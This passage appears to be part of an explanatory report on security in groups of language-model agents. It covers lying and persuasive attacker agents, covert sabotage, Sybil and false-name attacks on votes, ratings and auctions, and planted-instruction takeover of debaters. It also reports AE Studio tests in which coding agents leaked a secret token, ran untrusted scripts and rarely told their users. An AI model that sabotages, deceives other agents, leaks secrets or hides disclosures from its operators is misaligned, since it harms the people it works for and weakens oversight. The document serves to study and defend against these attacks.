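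Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents on an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. The 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven attackers in this setup, but groups often failed with far fewer. In one set of ten-run tests, they agreed in 70% of runs with no attackers, 10% with two and 30% with four. With so few runs, the rise from 10% to 30% is probably noise. With six attackers, no group agreed, even when the limit was raised from 10 rounds to 20 or 30.

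The researchers then added a simple filter from classical work on the problem. With n attackers, software removed the n highest and n lowest proposals from the others before an agent saw them. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. The filter also worked when it removed more proposals than necessary. When it removed six from each end, groups agreed in all ten runs with zero, two or four attackers, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% without it. In a second network, where agents heard only from their neighbours, groups already agreed most of the time and the filter added little.

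The attackers were easy to filter out because their instructions told them to push towards the ends of the range. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker that proposed numbers in the middle could get past the filter. Still, the experiment gives good reason to put the rule for reaching agreement into the harness and leave the model to form an opinion. It is less clear how to do this for a plan or a diagnosis, because software cannot sort arguments from lowest to highest and discard the ends.

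### One vote, but many listeners

The classical theory measures the threat by the number of liars and assumes that honest participants follow the protocol. It does not cover liars who change what honest participants think. Language-model agents decide by reading one another's arguments, so a liar can cast its own vote and also persuade several other agents to vote the same way. Those agents still count as honest under the classical definition because they correctly pass on their votes, even though the liar talked them into those votes.

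Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, measured this effect in groups of ten agents that discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of the agents argued for the same plausible false answer. The other, ordinary agents received no warning and no instruction to check facts. After each round, the researchers privately asked every ordinary agent for its answer. They tested six models on questions from three standard collections, keeping only those for which a screening model almost never gave the false answer by itself.

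Without an attacker, 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. In a group of ten, one attacker therefore won over about four of the nine others on average. Three attackers won over about four of the other seven, so roughly seven of the ten votes were for the false answer. The 3f + 1 bound allows at most three liars among ten agents, so a sound voting protocol would have delivered the same count to every agent, but on average that count would have favoured the false answer.

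Larger groups gave little protection. When Huang and colleagues paired one attacker with a single ordinary agent, that agent ended up with the false answer 45.6% of the time. On the same questions, the figure in groups of ten was 39.3%, not a statistically significant difference. Ordinary agents passed the error on to one another. With three attackers present, an agent that did not yet hold the false answer had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if no other ordinary agent had done so, and a 66% chance if at least five had. Agents that still held the correct answer rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their messages.

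Much of the attackers' influence did not show in the discussion. With three attackers, ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Many of those that had switched to the false answer ignored the claim in public or asked vague questions about it. An operator who read only the discussion would badly underestimate the damage. Asking agents in private would reveal the problem, but a secret ballot would not fix it, because it would collect the same false answers.

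The private answers might have only summarised the discussion, so the researchers asked the same agents specifically for their own view. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. Knowing the subject did not help much either. On one set of questions, the models HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers before the discussion. With three attackers, HY3 gave up 25% of the answers it had known and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

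These rates probably overstate the danger to a well-designed group. Most of the models were small or inexpensive. The agents relied on memory and had no stated duty to verify anything, whereas a maintenance agent can test whether a repair works. A language model also labelled all the answers, although a check by a second model lowered the 60.5% rate only to 57.8%. Still, the experiment shows that an honest majority does not by itself protect a group when the majority's only evidence is what other agents say.

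An attacker had much less effect in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Three ordinary agents running GPT-4o had ten rounds to gather at one of 21 positions on a line, while an insider tried to keep them apart. The ordinary agents had different mixtures of stubborn, suggestible and neutral personalities. Groups agreed in 95% of runs when a fourth ordinary agent replaced the insider, 86% when the insider simply had malicious instructions, and 83% when it had been trained by trial and error to prolong disagreement.

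The fall from 95% is too large to be chance over 500 runs, but chance may well explain the advantage of training. In one mixture of personalities, groups reached agreement in 96% of runs with the trained insider present and 82% with no insider, which suggests that 50 runs per mixture were too few. The trained insider chose only a position, which software inserted into a ready-made message, so it could not learn which arguments work. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a trained attacker could become.

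Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, tested four ways an attacker could sabotage a group of agents while sounding cooperative. The attacker could keep recommending a defensible but inferior option, gradually move the discussion to a different problem, present an invented fact as common knowledge, or slow the group down with needless checks and details. All four harmed performance on six sets of tasks, though by varying amounts, whether the agents worked under a coordinator, as peers or in layers.

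None of this requires contradictory messages, so comparing what each agent said would not expose it. Like the assistant's agent that kept postponing the staff meeting in Chugh and colleagues' paper, the delaying attacker need not say anything false. Xie and colleagues propose using personality questionnaires and behaviour monitoring to detect such agents, then correcting or removing them. The ten firms could use the questionnaires but could not remove one another's agents.

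False claims can also spread when nobody intends it. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents answer 1,317 questions over five rounds, with each agent reading its neighbours' earlier answers. The study describes the spread of claims using the reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above one. Without a defence, the number for false claims was 1.08, and 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the links.

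A defence checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and sometimes isolated them. It reduced the overall number to 0.81 and the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Huang and colleagues found far fewer errors without an attacker, but they tracked a single false answer per question and had screened out questions likely to produce it, whereas Jamshidi counted all unsupported and incorrect claims.

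### Why more suspicion is not enough

It seems natural to make agents more sceptical of one another. Two of Anthropic's experiments show why this can backfire.

One experiment tested whether an agent could notice that a source was lying. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each of which reported on part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

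The other experiment used a hidden profile, a type of task that psychologists devised for human groups. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four strengths, but each agent knows only a different one of them. Each agent therefore starts with three reasons to choose A and one to choose B, although the group together has four reasons to choose B. To choose correctly, the agents have to share what only they know and take seriously what only one other agent reports.

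Anthropic ran 400 such tasks per model, with groups of four agents choosing between two options. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, because the facts they shared favoured the worse option. The task itself was easy, since a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

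If agents ignore anything that only one of them reports, they discard the lying scout's false reports, which no other scout confirms. But they also discard all four of candidate B's strengths, which leaves A ahead by three to nothing. If they believe every report, the group can find candidate B, but the lying scout can mislead it. Making agents more or less suspicious in general therefore improves the result of one test and worsens the other.

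Agents can do better by checking whether a lone report contradicts other reports or only the group's preference. The lying scout's claim about a road conflicts with other scouts' claims about the same road, while the news that candidate B speaks Japanese conflicts only with the group's preference for A. An agent that compares reports about the same fact can reject the lie and still count B's Japanese in B's favour. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so one agent can have both skills. When only one agent is in a position to know something, there is no second report to compare, and a lie looks the same as valuable private information. The listener then has to judge by other things, such as the agent's record or its interest in the outcome.

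Berdoz and colleagues found that warning agents about attackers in their number game made agreement slower and less likely, even when there were no attackers. Groups running Qwen3-14B agreed in 75.4% of runs when the instructions did not mention attackers. When the instructions warned that attackers might be present, the rate fell to 59.1% and agreement took about twice as long. A warning may still be worthwhile if attacks are common, but the ten firms should expect it to slow down honest agents too.

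### How a persistent minority changes a convention

A group can also agree on something that nobody argued for. People drive on one side of the road because others do, and agents that meet repeatedly can develop conventions in the same way. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025) using the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. Two agents each choose a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't. Each agent remembers its own past rounds and goes on to play with other partners. The group comes to share one name even though no agent sees the whole group.

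In the experiments, some names won more often than others even when individual agents started with no preference, an effect the paper calls collective bias. Testing one agent alone would therefore not have revealed which convention the group would adopt. The experiments also added a committed minority of agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. Once this minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched to its name.

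A simplified example shows why the size of a committed minority matters so much. Take a group of twelve in which each ordinary agent uses the name it met most often in its last five rounds. If one agent is committed to a new name, each ordinary agent has a 1 in 11 chance of meeting it in any round, and will meet the new name in at least three of its last five rounds only about 0.7% of the time. With three committed agents, the figure is about 13%, which makes an ordinary agent roughly twenty times as likely to switch. Every agent that switches then exposes others to the new name.

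In experiments with people, the threshold is about 25% of the group. Estimates from outside the laboratory range from as little as 0.3% for some changes in language and social habits to 30–40% for gender conventions in company leadership. The threshold probably also varies across AI models and conventions.

Critics have objected that the models' behaviour cannot be distinguished from data leakage, meaning that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that this objection overlooks group dynamics, including collective bias and the tipping points at which small minorities prevailed. The objection weakens the claim that agents invent conventions from nothing. It matters less for a group's security, because a minority that can overturn a convention is a risk no matter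 where the agents learned to give way.

One such convention among the ten maintenance agents is the meaning of a rating of three out of five. If the 25% threshold applied to them, three agents that always gave ordinary work a five could change what the ratings mean for all ten, and one operator could run all three under different names.

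## Fake identities

A group of ten agents can tolerate three liars, but an agent on the task board can count only names, not the participants behind them. If anyone can create as many names as they like, an attacker acting alone can exceed any limit on the number of liars. John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), whose title refers to *Sybil*, a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

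Douceur distinguishes entities from identities. An entity is a participant, such as a firm and its computers. An identity is the name by which others recognise that entity across messages. A Sybil attacker is one entity that presents several identities as if each belonged to a separate entity.

Such attacks are older than AI agents. The Tor network hides who is visiting which website by passing traffic through several volunteers' servers, and it relies on those servers having different owners. Between 2017 and 2021, one operator, which investigators call KAX17, controlled more than 900 Tor servers, apparently to identify Tor's users.

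### How five extra names defeat ten honest agents

Suppose the ten maintenance agents are all honest and follow a rule that works as long as fewer than one third of the names on the board are faulty. If an outsider adds four names, it controls 4 of 14, or 29%, and the rule still works. If it adds a fifth, it controls 5 of 15, exactly one third, and the rule can fail.

Suppose a group has 14 names, ten belonging to honest agents and four to an attacker. Each agent acts on a result once ten names have confirmed it, and honest agents never confirm two different results. The ten honest agents can supply these confirmations by themselves, so the attacker cannot block a result by staying silent. The attacker also cannot get two contradictory results confirmed. That would take twenty confirmations from 14 names, so at least six names would have to confirm both results, and the attacker has only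 four.

If five of the 15 names are fake, no required number of confirmations works. If the agents still require ten, the attacker can tell five honest agents that a repair passed and the other five that it failed. Each side then counts ten confirmations, five honest and five fake, and the two sides act on opposite results. If the agents require eleven, the attacker can keep all five fake names silent, so the honest agents never get more than ten confirmations and the group can't decide.

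An attacker holds one third of all names once it has invented one for every two honest agents, so a group of 1,000 honest agents fails at 500 invented names. Attacking 1,000 honest agents costs a hundred times as much as attacking ten, but this is little protection if each name costs a fraction of a cent.

### What a participant can verify

Douceur asked whether the participants in a network could themselves prevent one entity from posing as several. In his model, participants learn about one another only through messages. A trusted authority could vouch that each name belongs to a different entity. Without such an authority, a participant has to rely on its own tests or on what other participants tell it.

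Agent 4 can check that all messages from one name come from the same sender if the sender signs them with a secret key. But one entity can make a thousand keys, so signatures can't show that two names belong to different entities. Douceur therefore considers testing for things that an entity has in limited supply, such as computing power. Agent 4 could send every name a different puzzle at the same time, each taking an ordinary computer one minute to solve, and accept only the names that answer within the minute, since one ordinary computer could not solve two puzzles in that time.

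An attacker whose computer is five times as powerful could answer for five names, which is enough to defeat the ten honest agents. Agent 4 cannot fix this by setting harder puzzles, because these would shut out the honest participants with the weakest computers first. In Douceur's analysis, the number of names an attacker can support is the ratio of its resources to those of the weakest participant the group will admit. This ratio can be very large for AI agents, because an operator can rent extra computing power only for the hour of the test.

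Agent 4 also has to test all the names at the same time, including those it accepted earlier. If it tests them one after another, a single ordinary computer can solve a puzzle for any number of names in turn.

Agent 4 could accept any name that two accepted names vouch for, rather than testing every name itself. An attacker that gets two names accepted can then use them to vouch for as many others as it likes. Requiring more names to vouch helps only if the attacker holds fewer accepted names than the number required, and agent 4 doesn't know how many the attacker holds.

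Honest vouchers can also mislead agent 4 if they run their tests at different times. Suppose the attacker is as weak as possible, with only one ordinary computer. It solves puzzles from agents 1 and 2 under one name, and later solves puzzles from agents 3 and 4 under another. After working through all ten agents, it has the five names it needs, each with two honest vouchers. Douceur shows that, in general, an attacker can obtain at least as many names as the number of honest participants divided by the number of vouchers required, rounded down.

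Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, participants can rule out Sybil attacks only under conditions he thought unrealistic for large networks. They must all have nearly equal resources, test all identities simultaneously across the whole network, and accept an identity only if more participants vouch for it than there are attackers.

The argument is about what participants can establish from messages, so it does not imply that every open group will suffer an attack or fail to notice one. Ten firms that know one another could check one another's identities with ten phone calls, but they would be relying on company registers and personal acquaintance, which act as an authority outside the network. Douceur pointed out that many supposedly decentralised systems also rely on outside authorities. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends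 on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

### Impersonation, collusion and openly running many agents

Security researchers do not always use "Sybil attack" as Douceur did, to mean inventing participants. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a hostile process that takes a legitimate agent's place. Douceur's meaning fits this badly because the number of participants stays the same. This is impersonation, and it gives the attacker the replaced agent's standing or access.

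Signatures are a remedy for impersonation but not for invented names. If agent 7 sends messages in agent 4's name, signatures will expose it because agent 7 does not have agent 4's key. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, the keys leaked. iAfrica quotes Ian Ahl of the company Permiso Security, who found that the site had briefly left credentials exposed, so anyone could pose as another agent. An attacker could have spoken for a well-known agent without adding an account.

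In collusion, the participants are distinct. If the firms behind agents 5, 6 and 7 agree to vote together, they have three votes between them, as the protocol intends. Any of these firms can leave the arrangement or report it to the others, and they can gain a fourth vote only by persuading a fourth firm. A Sybil attacker controls all of its identities, so it does not risk defection and can gain votes by creating more identities. The other agents cannot tell collusion from a Sybil attack by looking at the voting record.

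An operator can also run many agents without deceiving anyone. When Anthropic put 45 agents on a shared forum to look for security flaws, one operator controlled all of them and nobody relied on their being independent. The same agents would be carrying out a Sybil attack if they joined the maintenance board as the agents of 45 separate firms. The difference depends on whether the rest of the group believes the agents are independent and counts each one separately.

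### Invented names that praise one another

An attacker can profit from a rating system with fewer fake names than it would need to win a majority vote. Suppose agent 2 has finished ten repairs. Two agents checked and rated each one, and the twenty ratings average 4.6 out of five. The operator of agent 7 now adds five invented names to the board. Each posts a trivial repair, and the other four rate it five. The operator has done no useful work, but its five names have twenty top ratings between them, and all rank above agent 2 when the next well-paid task appears.

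The board could require at least twenty ratings before it ranks a name, but the operator could then post four more trivial repairs under each name. Giving more weight to ratings from highly rated agents is more promising, because praise from an unknown name would then count for little. Search engines similarly rank a web page by the importance of the pages that link to it.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, represent a reputation system as a network in which each link records how much one participant trusts another. They call a measure of reputation sybilproof if no participant can get a higher score, under any of its identities, by inventing identities and links among them. They call a measure symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on who the participants are. They show that no symmetric measure is sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such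 as a measure that gives everyone the same score.

In the proof, agent 7's operator invents ten names, one for each agent on the board, and has them rate one another exactly as the real agents do. The copy of agent 2 then has the same position among the invented names as agent 2 has among the real agents. A symmetric measure depends only on position, so it must give both the same score. The operator of a mediocre agent therefore gets a name whose reputation matches the best on the board.

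To avoid this result, a measure has to treat some participants differently from others. One way is to compute reputation from a particular agent's point of view. Suppose agent 4 has checked agent 7's repairs and trusts it to a value of 3, and no other honest agent has rated agent 7 or any of its invented names. Trust can pass from agent 4 to those names only through agent 7, so none of them can score above 3, even if they give each other perfect ratings. Agent 7 had already earned that score by itself. Cheng and Friedman worked out general conditions under which measures of this kind are sybilproof.

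Their definition protects each name's score but does not limit how many names can have a good score. If agent 4 calculates the flow of trust to each name separately, agent 7 and all five invented names can score 3. A vote open to every name with a score of at least 3 would then give agent 7's operator six votes. Personal scores also do not give ten firms a single ranking to share. The firms could agree on a few trusted agents and compute everybody's reputation from those agents' ratings, but whoever chooses the trusted agents would then have some of the power of a central authority.

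### Bidding under two names

An agent can gain from a false name in an auction, even though nobody votes or rates anyone. Suppose the group sells two hours on a shared test server, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. Agent 3 needs both hours for one long test, so it values the pair at $10 and a single hour at nothing. Agent 7 values each hour at $1.

The group uses a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a standard design that accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. Each winner pays the amount that the other bidders lose because it took part. If both agents bid honestly, agent 3 wins both hours and pays $2, which is what agent 7 would have gained if agent 3 had not bid. A bidder that uses only one name can never do better than bidding what the items are worth to it.

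Agent 7 now enters under two names. One bids $10 for the morning, the other bids $10 for the afternoon, and together they beat agent 3's bid of $10. The first name's payment is the value the others could get without it, minus the value they get with it. Without it, the others could get at most $10, from either agent 3's bid or the second name's. With it, they still get $10, because the second name wins the afternoon. The first name therefore appears to cause no loss and pays nothing, and the second pays nothing for the same reason. Agent 7 receives both hours free, although they are worth five times as much to agent 3.

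If agent 7 had bid $20 for the pair under one name, it would have paid $10. The fraud works because each invented bid makes the other appear to cause no loss to rival bidders. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) proved in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* that no auction of this kind can always give the items to those who value them most and also leave bidders with no reason to use false names.

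The danger from fake identities depends on what is for sale. In a second-price auction for one item, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so an extra name can only raise the price its owner pays. Yokoo and colleagues also found that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction is safe if a new bidder never adds more value to a larger set of bidders than to a smaller one. The server auction breaks this condition. A $10 bid for the morning adds nothing when agent 3 is the only other bidder, but it adds $10 once there is also a $10 bid for the afternoon. AI agents that buy bundles of computing time or data may often face this problem, because one part of a bundle can be useless without the rest.

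### When false names help everyone

In some systems, participants pay one another in tokens that are worthless outside the group. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) analyses what happens when participants in such a system use several names. In the paper's model, each request for help costs one token. The system picks a helper at random from those able and willing to do the work, and the helper earns the token. Participants who have enough tokens stop volunteering until they have spent some.

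Extra names make a participant more likely to be picked to fulfil a request. Let r be the chance that a participant earns a token in a given round if it volunteers, divided by the chance that it has a request somebody else could fulfil. Let k be the number of tokens at which it stops volunteering. In the long run, it can pay for a fraction (r − r^(k+1)) / (1 − r^(k+1)) of its requests, or k/(k + 1) if r is exactly 1. The table shows this fraction for a participant with k = 4 whose r is 0.5 when it uses one name.

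| Names it uses | r | Requests it can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 92% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 97% |

A participant gains a lot from a second name but very little from a fourth. Kash and colleagues infer that a modest cost per name would keep most participants from creating many. They also warn against waiting to impose that cost, because when many participants use extra names, those with a single name find less work and have a stronger reason to invent names as well.

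A few participants with many names can raise the group's total welfare. They quickly earn the tokens they need and then stop volunteering, which leaves work for others. They also rarely run out of tokens, so they keep making requests that others can earn from. In one example, total welfare rose once these participants had at least two extra names each, but participants with a single name remained worse off than before until the others had at least eight extra names each.

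The same process can also make the economy collapse. More tokens per participant usually mean that fewer requests go unpaid, but above a certain level, earning another token is not worth the effort and everyone stops volunteering. In the example Kash and colleagues calculated, this happened at a little over ten tokens per participant when nobody used extra names. When one fifth of the participants had one extra name each, the economy collapsed at 9.5 tokens, a level that had been close to ideal without the extra names. A small number of false names could therefore collapse a system whose designer had set the money supply as high as seemed safe.

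Kash and colleagues don't recommend tolerating false names for their benefits. They prove that if all participants are alike, a designer can do at least as well by changing the number of tokens. If participants differ, false names can in theory do better, but only if people happen to create the right number.

The analysis assumes fixed prices and participants who choose the best strategy for themselves, and its figures are calculated rather than observed. Language-model agents may set their limits badly or keep working when they don't need tokens. The qualitative lesson should still apply to them, since fake identities affect how work and money circulate as well as who wins a vote.

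Collusion had more benign effects in the same model. Participants who pool their tokens seldom run out, and they compete less for work, which usually benefits outsiders too. But if they can pass jobs to one another, each can volunteer on behalf of the whole group, which has the same effect as one participant using several names. AI agents can easily hand a computing task to a partner and return the answer as their own, so colluding agents may well behave like Sybils.

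### Moltbook

Moltbook makes it easy for one person to appear as many participants. According to Notebookcheck, an agent signs up and returns a link, and its owner then posts on X to confirm control of it. The post shows that someone controls the agent, but not whether that person also controls others.

The figures Reid and colleagues cite imply an average of 88 agents per owner, but most owners could have one agent while a few have hundreds of thousands. Counting owners whom the researchers could not identify would lower the average.

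The pattern of activity reveals more about fake identities than the number of accounts does. At one point, four accounts were writing 32% of all comments on the site, with less than a second between their posts. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

The timing strongly suggests that one operator ran all four accounts. But they were prominent mainly because they posted so many comments, and four accounts are very few on a site with over 1.5 million agents. This was a small Sybil attack if the operator used four accounts to get around a posting limit or to make one opinion look like four, and spam otherwise.

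*Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, in Science News, also describes manipulative scams on Moltbook and people who controlled some of its apparent agents behind the scenes. A person who writes through one agent's account misleads readers about who is speaking, but does not add to the number of speakers. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that agents' names are easy to create and unreliable, but weaker evidence of successful Sybil attacks.

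### Pressure from a crowd of agents

AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, tested what a crowd of unfamiliar agents can get an agent to do. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, coding agents built on nine models had to repair a faulty pricing service. They had instructions to keep an access token secret. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but the forum required visitors to hand over the token and run an untrusted setup script.

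In 181 trials, the coding agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. The company's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, said that models gave up the token at the first opportunity.

The forum had the structure of a Sybil attack, because the testers had set up all 24 agents and presented them as a community. However, the comparison does not show that their number made the difference, because the crowd also offered the solution in return for the token and the script. A single stranger making the same offer might have been just as effective, and AE Studio would have had to test that separately. Pressure unrelated to the size of the crowd can also have a large effect. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that failure would mean replacement, 34% ran the script, compared with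 19% without that threat.

Results also varied widely between models, which averages don't show. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for many of the leaks. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that providers' content filters cut short the trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so those models have no complete score.

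In another 49 runs, the researchers did not mention the forum to the agents. Agents opened it in 80% of the runs and signed up in 59%. Three posted the token and five ran the script. An attacker may therefore not need to approach its targets, since some agents will find and join a crowd that seems able to help.

The operator may also not learn of the leak. Of 43 agents that gave away the token, only eight told their users without being asked, although all 43 admitted it when asked directly. The 43 must include agents from other trials, since they are more than 15% of 181. An operator that routinely asks its agents what they disclosed would apparently learn of most leaks, at least with these models.

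### How much each extra voice adds

Huang and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of how much extra names help in an argument. In groups of ten agents, attackers argued for a false answer. The researchers controlled all the attackers, but the ordinary agents took them for separate participants. The first attacker raised the share of ordinary agents that ended with the false answer by about 44 percentage points, while the second and third together added only about 16 more.

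In a vote, each fake identity adds as much as the last until the attacker has enough to win. But if agents decide by listening to arguments, an attacker may achieve with one persuasive identity most of what it could with many. Limiting each operator to one identity would therefore fully protect a vote count from fake votes, but an attacker would keep much of its power to persuade.

An attacker can sometimes make one agent count as several without creating fake identities. In *MAD-Spear*, Cui and Du (2025) attacked debates among AI agents by using planted instructions to take over a small minority of the debaters. Each captured agent then gave several plausible but wrong answers, which exploited the other agents' tendency to conform. Taking over an existing agent is not a Sybil attack, but the extra answers have a similar effect if the other agents treat each one as a separate opinion. Identity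 checks would miss these answers because they all come from genuine debaters. A simpler defence would be for the debate software to accept only one answer per agent in each round.

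## Many copies of one model

Suppose the ten maintenance agents belong to ten separate firms and every name on the board is genuine. If all ten run the same language model and one misses a faulty repair, the others may miss it too. Ten honest participants would then behave like one, which is the reverse of a Sybil attack. Correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a prompt or a source of information.

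Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine five agents that screen payments for fraud, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters discover wording that the base model always misreads. All five agents approve the fraudulent payments, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The agents can all make this mistake without influencing one another, so a secret ballot before any discussion would not prevent it.

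### A thousand operators with the same model

Suppose a thousand people each run one agent, all on the same model, and the agents vote on whether a program is safe to install. This is not a Sybil attack by Douceur's definition, because each of the thousand entities has only one identity. Any operator can change their agent's instructions or withdraw it. An identity check would correctly accept all the agents.

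How much weight the votes deserve depends on what the group is deciding. If the question is how to spend a shared budget, each operator has a claim to a vote, provided its agent reports what the operator wants. Whether a program is safe is a question of fact, so the votes matter only as evidence, and a thousand copies of one model may provide little more evidence than a single copy.

The case is closer to a Sybil attack if somebody can steer the shared model. A developer that secretly altered the model to favour its own products would control a thousand votes that the group counts as independent. An outsider could also win all of those votes with one argument that misleads the model. Limiting each operator to one identity would not stop the developer or the outsider.

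### Counting independent votes

Survey researchers have a similar problem, because ten people from one household tell them less than ten strangers do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish to AI models:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between the agents' errors. r is 0 if knowing one agent's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if the agents always err together.

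The formula comes from comparing how much vote results vary by chance. If n independent agents are each right with probability p, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so larger groups give steadier results. A correlation of r between agents' votes multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. The effective number of votes is the number of independent agents whose share of correct votes would have the same variance.

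With 100 agents and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the hundred votes count as about 3.3 independent votes. The denominator equals nr + (1 − r), which is at least nr, so the effective number of votes never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
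| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

### When a bigger majority stops helping

The effective number of votes does not determine how often the majority is right. For example, in two large groups answering yes-or-no questions, the average agent might be right 80% of the time and r might be 0.25. Neither group's effective number of votes could then exceed four.

Suppose two groups of agents both average about 80% accuracy. In the first, every agent gets the easy half of the questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the others. A majority vote among enough agents is right almost every time, because most agents are right even on the hard questions. In the second, each agent has an 87% chance on nine questions in ten, but the tenth is misleading and only 20% of agents get it right. Voting can raise this group's accuracy to 90% but no higher, however many agents are added.

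*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, its majority settles on the right answer if the influences its members share make each of them more likely to be right than wrong, and on the wrong answer if those influences make each more likely to be wrong. Voting therefore corrects errors that agents make independently, but not errors that most of them share.

Shared mistakes limited the accuracy of a vote among 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The majority answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. To use the best model instead of the vote, an operator would have needed a set of questions with known answers to identify it.

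Correlated failure also makes the 3f + 1 bound less reassuring. Ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones, which helps only if four are unlikely to fail at once. Suppose a malformed entry on the task board gives each agent a 5% chance of misreporting the others' votes. The chance that four or more misreport is about 0.1% if the agents fail independently, but 5% if they all fail together. A hundred agents can tolerate 33 faulty ones, but if they run the same model and fail together, the chance of exceeding that limit is still 5%.

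### Agents that have the same idea

Anthropic saw agents make the same choice even when they had far more options than in a vote. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started work at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work in the code repository, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop".

In a writers' workshop, agents wrote short stories and criticised one another's work. They had no guidance on subject matter, yet several agents in more than one run titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

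Anthropic also asked a group of agents to work together while each created something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code into a runnable program. The agents could message one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

The agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in a given round but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

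Anthropic chose these cases as illustrations and reports no comparison with people doing the same tasks, so they show that agents converge but not how much more than people do. Convergence is harmless when two stories have the same title, but more dangerous when agents share a limited resource, as when Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue.

### How far mixing models helps

Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models,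 even when their developers and designs differed.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten question sets, pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would explain.

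Kohli measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. By a rougher estimate, panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

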